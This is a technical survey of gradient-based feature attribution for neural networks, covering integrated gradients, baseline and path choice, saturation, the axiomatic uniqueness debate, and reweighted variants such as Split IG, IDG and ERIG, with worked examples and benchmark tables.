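# How surface shape and input distribution distort gradient-based attribution

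## Gradients, paths and the surfaces they measure

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by scoring the parts of its input. If the model labels photographs, the parts are pixels and the scores form a heatmap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that grades eye disease from a picture of the retina, where the scores help a doctor see which part of the picture led to the grade. Gradient-based methods compute such scores from derivatives, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as the input changes. Derivatives take little compute, because one backward pass through a neural network, the same operation used in training, gives the slope for every pixel.

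The trained model is a function $F$ that turns a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into a single number. For a classifier, that number is usually the probability of one class or its logit, the raw score from which the network computes the probability. An attribution is a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ represents the contribution of feature $x_i$ to $F(x)$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to explain, so infinitely many lists fit. Anyone designing an attribution method therefore has to add further requirements.

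### From the gradient to integrated gradients

The simplest score is the input gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$. If the derivative for some pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. This estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and the derivative is not weighted by the pixel's current brightness.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, giving the score $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models. If $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, then $w_ix_i$ is exactly the amount that feature $i$ adds to the output, and practitioners have long inspected these products when debugging predictions. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so the method uses the gradient at the input instead. But the gradient at one point can be a poor measure of a feature's whole contribution,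 most obviously where the output has gone flat (saturation).

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects slopes over a distance. It needs a second input $x'$, the baseline, to stand for the absence of whatever the model is looking for. IG then moves in a straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the amount the feature has changed:

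$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path completed. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for images. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the vector by which the network represents the word) with zeros, which they concede is not a valid input. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's score is close to zero. With a black baseline, the formula gives a black pixel an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it, because the pixel equals its baseline value.

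No one solves the integral exactly for a real network. Instead, a program takes $m$ evenly spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the sum reduces to gradient times input.

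How can anyone tell that the number of steps was large enough? IG has a property called completeness: its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes three lines. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at fraction $\alpha$ of the way. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

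Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right side into the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. If the sum of the computed scores is far from this total, the remedy is to use more integration steps.

Nothing in the argument requires a straight line. For any smooth path $\gamma$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input, the score

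$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

adds up to the same total. Completeness therefore checks the bookkeeping. It gives no assurance that the shares went to the right features.

### One product, several answers

The difficulty appears even in a function of two features, such as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. Between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the attributions from a complete method must sum to 1. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $x_1$.

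On the straight line, both features equal $\alpha$, so both slopes equal $\alpha$ and each feature receives $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$. If $x_1$ moves first instead, $x_2$ is still 0 while $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, so the slope along $x_1$ is 0 and $x_1$ receives 0. Then $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ already at 1, so the slope along $x_2$ is 1 throughout and $x_2$ receives the full attribution of 1.

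| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG, straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Path that moves $x_1$ first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Path that moves $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient times input gives a total attribution of 2 in this example, twice the correct total of 1. The numerical approximation of IG with $m$ steps also overestimates the total, by $1/m$. One step gives 2, 20 steps give 1.05, and 300 steps give about 1.003.

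Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same product and keep the straight line, but move the baseline to $(1,0)$. The scores are again 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, but $x_1$ now scores 0 because it never changes. On the path that moved $x_1$ first, it did change, but the change had no effect on the product at that point.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves their product unchanged, and the two variables are equal at both ends of the path, so it seems right to score them equally. No other single path guarantees this for every symmetric function. However, changing one variable at a time and averaging over the two orders also gives equal halves for the product, and the two methods disagree on other functions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit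 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number at every point of the line after the start, while the average over orders gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective.

### Two surfaces with one name

All these slopes are slopes of the output surface. For the product, imagine $x_1$ and $x_2$ as directions on the floor of a room and the output as height above the floor. The surface is a saddle that is flat along both axes. The path that moves $x_1$ first runs along a flat axis and then climbs, while the straight line climbs all the way, gently at first. A real image classifier has thousands of input directions, one for each pixel, but its output still forms a surface over them.

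Many papers call a surface of this kind a loss landscape, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The term also has an older meaning. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the loss landscape as the graph of the average training loss as a function of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each point on that surface is a different model, whereas each point on the surface that attribution measures is a different input to one trained model. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) distinguishes the two as the "weight loss landscape" and the "input loss landscape". In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) describe their study of inputs as inverting the usual arrangement, with the model fixed and the data varying.

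Findings about weight space need a separate argument before they can be applied to input space, and vice versa. Training often ends in a flat region of weight space, but that flatness alone does not show that heatmaps will be stable. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) considers networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's input by ten therefore multiplies its output by ten. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, so its input gradients and IG scores also stay the same. Yet the paper proves that such rescaling can make a minimum in weight space arbitrarily sharp, provided it was not perfectly flat to begin with.

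Still, the surfaces are not unrelated. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, $W_1$. The derivative with respect to $W_1$ and the derivative with respect to the input therefore share a factor, and one bounds the other:

$$\|\nabla_x F\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_{W_1} F\|$$

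For a model that fits its training data perfectly under squared loss, a flat minimum therefore limits the average squared size of the input gradient at the training points. The bound includes the size of $W_1$, so it still holds under the rescaling trick. Ma and Ying also trained networks on two image datasets and found that the sizes of the two gradients rose and fell together. However, they bound only the length of the gradient, at or near the training data. Attribution depends on how that length is divided among the features, and IG uses gradients along a line that may run far from any training example.

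### The data manifold

Most possible images look like static. The images that people photograph, draw or scan occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. They are usually assumed to lie near a smooth set with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, an assumption called the manifold hypothesis. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a collection of images constructed to satisfy this hypothesis. Each image shows a single shape, such as a heart, and has 64 by 64 pixels, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The heart images differ only in the heart's size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position, so together they form a curved four-dimensional sheet in that space, called the data manifold.

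The tangent space at a picture consists of the directions in which it can change slightly and remain on the sheet. Nudging the heart to the right is one such direction, which brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens pixels along its left. Brightening one pixel in an empty corner takes the picture off the sheet, because no heart in the collection has a stray dot. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) split any gradient into a part within the tangent space and a part at right angles to it. A random direction lies almost entirely outside the tangent space. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the pixel space has $d$, the expected fraction of the direction's length within the tangent space is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For a set of handwritten digits that they generated, with 10 dimensions among 1,024 pixels, that is roughly 0.1.

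A straight line between two images quickly leaves the sheet. The midpoint between a heart on the left and a heart on the right is a picture of two faint hearts, which the collection does not contain. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes that blending two photographs of faces pixel by pixel generally produces a noisy or implausible image. The line that IG follows from a black image also leaves the sheet, because it passes through dimmed hearts and brightness is not one of the four things that vary.

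"On the manifold" is a precise notion for the hearts but an approximate one for photographs, because nobody knows the manifold of ordinary data exactly. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, for which the expected dimension is three (two for the camera's position and one for the light). Eight estimators gave values from 3.5 to 25.7. For images of the handwritten digit 1, the estimates ranged from about 8 to 85.

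### What counts as a misleading score

Researchers who complain that attributions misrepresent importance have at least three different complaints in mind.

An integrated gradients (IG) score may not match the effect of changing the feature. Let $f(x) = x(3 - x)$ with baseline 0. At $x = 2$ the output is 2, so IG gives the feature a score of 2, but the slope there is −1, so raising the feature lowers the output. At $x = 3$ the output and the score are both 0, although the slope is −3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalises the problem to methods that are complete and linear, including IG. It shows that for moderately rich classes of model, without strong further assumptions, we cannot conclude that the scores help a person do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave on changed inputs.

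Part of the trouble is that "changing a feature" can mean several things. When the product $x_1x_2$ equals 1, setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output, so each feature has an effect of 1. Two scores that sum to 1 cannot match both effects. A score may therefore be correct for one kind of change and wrong for another, so a fair test has to specify the change in advance, as activation patching does inside language models.

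A second complaint is that the scores miss the features known to decide the label. Researchers alter the data so that they know which features those are. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) first reassigns labels so that the original image content no longer predicts them, then adds a watermark at the top or bottom edge, depending on the new label. A model that reaches high accuracy must be using the watermark, so a good heatmap should highlight it. The first step is important because a network may not use every feature its designers intended. *AttributionLab* (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to count, but the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data using the edge objects alone. A heatmap that ignored the centre would have described this network correctly but been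 marked wrong against the designers' intended features.

The remaining complaint is instability, meaning that two inputs a person cannot tell apart receive very different scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues explain in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) that an attacker can look for such a pair by choosing a target heatmap and searching for a tiny change to the image that moves its heatmap towards the target while the predicted label stays the same. Instability makes a heatmap hard to use, but it does not prove that the method miscalculated, because slopes do differ between neighbouring points where the output surface has high curvature. Stability does not prove much by itself either, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable.

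### Five views of the cause

Some researchers blame saturation, which gives an important feature a tiny gradient, so they integrate gradients along a path. However, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows that integrated gradients (IG) also returns zero when the whole path is flat. Others keep the integral but replace the straight path, and *FRInGe* (2026) lists alternatives that gradually blur the image, climb the loss surface or follow a learned manifold. A third group blames curvature, arguing that the gradient changes too fast from point to point to be informative. They average or smooth gradients, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) warns that a single fixed path can accumulate noise. A fourth group points to training, which constrains the output on real inputs but leaves the slope in directions off the data manifold largely free. Bordt and colleagues therefore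 want attributions that align with the manifold's tangent space. A fifth group objects to baselines that never occur, such as the average state of a physical system in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), because the model may never have learned to handle them. This group would use realistic inputs for comparison instead.

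## Integrated gradients as the answer to flat regions

### A steep start and a flat end

Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and outputs $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, while the slope, $5e^{-5x}$, falls from 5 to 0.034. The gradient at $x = 1$ therefore gives the feature a score of 0.034, about a thirtieth of the change the feature produced. Gradient times input gives the same score.

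Saturation would do little harm if it shrank every score by the same factor, because a heatmap shows only relative sizes. But features can saturate to different degrees. Suppose a weak second feature is added, so that the output is $1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.1x_2$. At $(1,1)$ the gradient is 0.034 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first, although moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output ten times as much as moving $x_2$ does. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zeros gives 0.993 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$, because its path crosses the steep stretch before the plateau.

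The steep stretch is short, so few evenly spaced points land on it. The numerical sum for $x_1$ is 0.874 with 20 steps, which is 12 per cent too low, and 0.985 with 300 steps.

### Dimming the input

To see how common saturation is in real networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, began with GoogleNet, a 22-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, yet most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was using the background, they blacked out those regions. The probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the network did not need those pixels to identify the camera.

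They then took thirty random photographs and multiplied every pixel value by a factor $\alpha$ that ran from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). In every case the probability of the top class levelled off before $\alpha$ reached 1, and for most pictures by about $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers also flattened, so the final conversion to probabilities was not the only cause. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that training produces the plateau, because once the network has learned a feature well, typical inputs lie far from the decision boundary and the gradient becomes small.

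The gradients were much larger in the dim versions of the camera picture than in the bright ones, and these large gradients fell on the camera itself. Adding up the gradients over all brightness levels gave the first version of integrated gradients (IG). In a test on 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the highest attribution lowered the network's score more when IG chose the pixels than when the plain gradient did. Sundararajan and colleagues caution that the score may drop simply because the network has never seen pictures with blacked-out pixels. On 82 of 100 images with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, IG also placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box than the plain gradient did, although the average gain was only 8.4 percentage points.

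The effect also appeared in networks that process molecules and text. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, saturation appeared only in the last tenth of the path. In a language model that predicts the next word, the predictions generally flattened near full scale. When that model predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more", IG assigned 0.66 to "more", while the gradient assigned it −0.0009.

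Sundararajan and colleagues suggest why a network's behavior on scaled-down inputs could help explain its prediction on the original. For images, they presume that the training set contained some dark photographs. A partly scaled molecule is not a molecule, so for molecules they speculate that scaling the input up from zero triggers most of the events that lead to the prediction, because many networks consist of ReLU units that switch on at different points as the input grows.

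### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

The 2017 paper kept the method but argued for it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues explain there that none of the experiments they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from side effects of altering the data. They turned to axioms, properties that a good method ought to have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature has a non-zero score.
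- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores, whatever their internal wiring.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
- Completeness: the summing property already proved for IG.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they score equally.

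The plain gradient violates sensitivity. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there, so the output increases by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, while the gradient at 2 is 0. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the layers, avoid this problem by using finite differences instead of gradients. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so their scores can depend on how the network implements the function.

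Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that IG is the only method that satisfies the axioms. First, they used a theorem from economics, about sharing a joint cost among the people who caused it, to argue that only methods that integrate along a path satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. Then they argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

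Neither step holds as they stated it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand rises and cost shares are never negative. A classifier's output can fall as a feature increases, and its features can have negative scores. Without those assumptions, the axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, a path for the product $x_1x_2$ could go once around the unit square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to $(0,0)$, and then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. This path gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers the product.

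Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, use a counterexample to show a different gap in the symmetry argument. The axiom applies only when two features start equal and end equal, so a rule can satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and curving in all others. Their rule's path from $(0,0)$ to $(1, 1.5)$ passes through $(0.44, 0.69)$ at halfway instead of $(0.5, 0.75)$, which changes the two features' scores for the product from 0.75 each to 0.77 and 0.73. Lerma and Lucas call the rule artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

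They also repair the proof of completeness, which had assumed only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. Completeness holds if the output changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in input and the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail in simple cases. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the diagonal, so IG scores are undefined along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

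Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restore uniqueness by adding axioms. One is non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. This excludes the path around the square. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, it leaves only methods that average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Any of several further axioms can then narrow these paths to the straight line.

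| Further requirement | What it demands | What must accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged | Symmetry, and a single path on which no feature reverses |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to feature values | Linearity, completeness, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
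| Symmetric monotonicity | If one model is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as a second model is in another, its score per unit of change is at least as large | Linearity, completeness, dummy; also non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks |
| A rule for products of powers | With a zero baseline, $x_1^{100}x_2$ gives 100/101 of the total to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$ | Scores for polynomial approximations must approach those for the function; smooth models only |

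Scale invariance and symmetry together force a straight path when every feature differs from its baseline. A change of units can then make each feature run from 0 to 1. Since all the features start equal and end equal, symmetry requires them to move together along a straight line. Changing the units back stretches the line but does not bend it. The Lerma and Lucas rule violates scale invariance because the bend in its path depends on differences between feature values, which change with the units.

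Proportionality separates IG from the Shapley value, which averages each feature's effect over all orders of changing one feature at a time. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 2)$, with a baseline of zeros, the output is 27. IG divides it into 9 and 18, in proportion to the inputs, whereas the Shapley value gives 10 and 17. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a model, and they think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose. The repaired theorems show that anyone who accepts a certain set of requirements must use IG, but they don't establish whether those requirements suit pixels in a photograph.

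### What an axiom says about one score

The guarantees about a single feature's score cover special cases. If the model ignores the feature, its score is zero. If only that feature differs from the baseline, its score is the whole change in output. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score is the change in its function.

But we cannot infer from an IG score how the output will respond to a small change in the input, as the example of $x(3 - x)$ showed. Even two models with the same score can respond differently. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, $1 - e^{-5x}$ and the straight line $0.993x$ both have IG scores of 0.993, but their slopes at $x = 1$ are 0.034 and 0.993. The saturated gradient, not the IG score, correctly measures the effect of a slight increase in the input.

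*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is invalid without further assumptions for any complete and linear method, including Shapley values and IG.

An IG score is also zero when the function is flat along the whole path. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is flat between 0 and 1, even though any increase beyond 1 raises the output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* shows that smooth activation functions have nearly the same problem, with gradients that are tiny instead of zero.

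### Large gradients on level ground

A plateau after a rise seems to distort attribution less. Sarpong and Commey warn that near-zero gradients along a long stretch of the path shrink the scores of important features. With a single feature, completeness rules this out. When the input of the exponential example moves from 1 to 10, roughly nine tenths of the path is flat, but IG still gives the feature a score of 1.000 because the flat stretch barely changes the total. A plateau distorts the scores when the gradients on it are large.

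That can happen with as few as two features. As in the proof of completeness, the rate at which the output changes along the line, $dF/d\alpha$, is a sum with one term for each feature, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, $x_1 - x_2$ stays at zero as both features rise together from 0 to 1, but its gradient is $(1, -1)$ throughout, so IG gives scores of 1 and −1. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so the terms can cancel in many ways.

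Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For each photograph, they tracked the logit of the correct class in 200 steps along the line from a zero baseline to the photograph. They split the integral at the point $\alpha^*$ where the logit had completed 90 per cent of its rise. By completeness, the scores from the rising part (Left IG) sum to 90 per cent of the change in output, and those from the flat part (Right IG) sum to 10 per cent. These sums do not show how large the individual scores are, so they also compared the norm of each part's scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

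| Average result | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split point $\alpha^*$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Norm of flat part ÷ norm of rising part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity, rising and flat parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, rising part and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, flat part and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Ablation score, rising part (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
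| Ablation score, flat part | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Ablation score, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Instability, rising part (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Instability, flat part | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Instability, full IG | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

In all three networks the flat part contributed more than the rising part. This contradicts the usual explanation that IG works because it draws mainly on the stretch where the output rises. When Miglani and colleagues moved the split to 99 per cent of the rise, the ratio of the flat part's norm to the rising part's was still 1.6 for Inception-v3 and 1.05 for ResNet-50, but it fell to 0.76 for VGG-19.

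They attribute the ratio to the plateau's length. Individual gradients are smaller on the plateau than at their peak during the rise, but the plateau covers more of the path. That fits Inception-v3, where the plateau covers 72 per cent of the path on average. For VGG-19, the plateau and the rise are almost equally long, yet the ratio is still 1.7. Averaging may account for some of this, because an average of ratios gives extra influence to photographs that saturate very early.

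Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two heatmaps regardless of their overall magnitude, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The heatmaps from the flat and rising parts agree weakly, and the full IG map is more similar to the one from the flat part.

A large contribution from the plateau can be correct, as in the example of $x_1 - x_2$, where both features matter and both scores are right. The ablation test checks whether the scores are informative. Miglani and colleagues set pixels to zero in steps of 10 per cent of the image, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two output curves. An uninformative ranking would give an area of zero. Gradients from the plateau gave an area well above zero, so they carry information about the model, but gradients from the rising part gave an area almost twice as large.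 The rising part alone beat full IG by 11 to 17 per cent. The test may favour the rising part, because it sets pixels to zero and the rising part consists of inputs near the all-zero baseline.

To measure stability, they added small random noise to each image ten times and recorded the largest change in the scores relative to their norm. Scores from the rising part were the most stable in every network, but they still changed by more than half their norm, so saturation explains only some of the instability.

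### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

These measurements concern logits. The 2016 experiments on GoogleNet integrated the gradients of probabilities, and the two choices weight the path differently. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ for its probability, and $t$ for the class under explanation. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1 - p_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} \;-\; \sum_{i \ne t} p_t\,p_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}$$

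The first term is the gradient of the target logit multiplied by $p_t(1 - p_t)$. This factor peaks at 0.25 when the probability is one half. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0099, and for the reflex camera it was about 0.006. The remaining terms bring in the other classes, so adding the same function to every logit does not change the probability's gradient.

At a single input, the factor shrinks the target logit's gradient by the same proportion at every pixel, so the gradient's pattern doesn't change. Along a path, the factor gives the most weight to points where the probability is far from both 0 and 1. If the probability ends close to 1, explaining the probability instead of the logit therefore reduces the plateau's contribution, and the ratios that Miglani and colleagues found for logits may not hold for probabilities.

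The muting does not always solve the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues saw saturation in 2016 even for images whose final probability was well below 1, and a plateau at a probability of one half gets the largest possible weight. The factor is also 0.0099 when the probability is 0.01, so if much of a logit's rise happens while its class is still improbable, that rise counts for little. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total.

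### Reweighting the line

Instead of relying on the softmax, one can choose the weights directly. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) gives the general form, with a non-negative weight $g(\alpha)$ for each point of the line:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 g(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The usual cost is completeness. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* derives the shortfall, the output change minus the sum of the scores, as

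$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - g(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

This is zero if the weight equals 1 wherever the output changes, and in general it is not zero.

Miglani and colleagues propose a fix, Split IG, which separates the two parts of the path and lets the user rely on Left IG. In effect, this sets the weight to 1 up to $\alpha^*$ and to 0 beyond. The shortfall is a known 10 per cent, which is easy to accept. A less obvious drawback is that Left IG equals ordinary IG for a different picture, the one at $\alpha^*$. For Inception-v3, that picture is on average only 28 per cent of the way from the baseline to the photograph, so Left IG misses any faint detail that the network starts to use only in the last 70 per cent of the path.

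*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* weights the line in the opposite direction. Its simplest version sets $g(\alpha) = \alpha$ to suppress noisy gradients near the baseline. This lowers the score in the exponential example from 0.993 to 0.192, because the function is steepest near the baseline, where the weights are small. No fixed weighting suits every model, since the informative stretch can fall anywhere on the line.

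Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) multiplies each gradient by the slope of the model's output along the line, $dF/d\alpha$. A point on a perfect plateau then contributes nothing, a property that Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) propose as a new axiom for path methods. The integral becomes an average over equal steps in output instead of equal steps in brightness. After a first pass over the line, IDG also places more sampling points where the output grows. In one example, 31 of 50 points fall in the first fifth of the path, where the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2.

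In tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, IDG came first in all twelve comparisons with IG, Left IG and two methods that bend the path. One of the tests deletes pixels from the highest score down and records the average probability that remains, so lower is better. On ResNet101, IG scored 0.181, Left IG 0.148 and IDG 0.108. Only part of the gain comes from the weights. In a separate comparison using an insertion test, where higher is better, IG scored 0.513 and IDG 0.546 with evenly spaced points, and the new placement of points raised IDG to 0.586.

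Walker and colleagues state that IDG keeps IG's axioms when the output never decreases, but their formula does not support this. The scores add up to $\int_0^1 (dF/d\alpha)^2\, d\alpha$ rather than to the change in output. In the exponential example, the output never decreases and rises by 0.993, but the scores add up to 2.5. Linearity also fails, because doubling a model's output multiplies its IDG scores by four. Signs become unreliable too, because the weight is negative where the output falls. For $f(x) = -x$ between 0 and 1, IG gives −1 and IDG gives 1. For $x_1 - x_2$, IDG scores both features zero because the output stays level along the line. The proposed axiom requires this result, even though removing either feature would change the output by 1. IDG scores are therefore better suited to ranking pixels than to measuring their contributions.

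*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) introduces a newer repair, ERIG, that divides the change in output at each step among the features. The weights are proportional to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. They sum to 1 at every step, so the scores sum to the total change in output, which restores completeness. The output barely changes on a plateau, so a step there cannot produce large opposing scores. But the method breaks the dummy axiom, because $e^0 = 1$ and a pixel with no effect on the model therefore still receives a share. It also gives every feature in a step the same sign, so a pixel that holds the output down during a rise counts as a contributor to the rise.

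On 100 ImageNet images, Myana and colleagues found that the output along the path is typically flat at both the start and the end. Left IG removes only the flat end, whereas ERIG gives little weight to either. In tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels, ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor across six networks was just 0.44 per cent. An earlier method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), divides the change in output at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients, and achieves most of the same benefit. On ViT-Base, the deletion scores were 0.649 for IG, 0.494 for IDGI and 0.490 for ERIG, where lower is better. Ordinary IG still came first on ResNet101 in one test, which restores pixels to a blurred image and measures how soon the network classifies it correctly.

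## Paths that follow the model's surface

Split IG and its successors keep the straight line from baseline to input and change only how much each part of it counts. Other researchers blame the line itself. Its route depends only on the two endpoints, so it can cross regions with large gradients that have little to do with the prediction. These researchers use the model's gradients to choose the path instead.

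### Gradients that point across the path

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the full gradient and the slope in the direction of travel along the line from a black image to a photograph. Only the slope determines how fast the output changes along the line, but the full gradient was about ten times as large. In one example, the output had almost stopped changing 30 per cent of the way along the line, but the gradient stayed large to the end.

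Suppose two pixels both rise from 0 to 1 while the gradient stays at (5.5, −4.5). This gradient is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which points along the path, and (5, −5), which is perpendicular to it. The full gradient is about ten times as long as the part along the path. The output rises by only 1, but IG gives the pixels scores of 5.5 and −4.5. The perpendicular part adds 5 to one score and subtracts 5 from the other, so the scores still sum to 1 and a completeness check doesn't detect the distortion.

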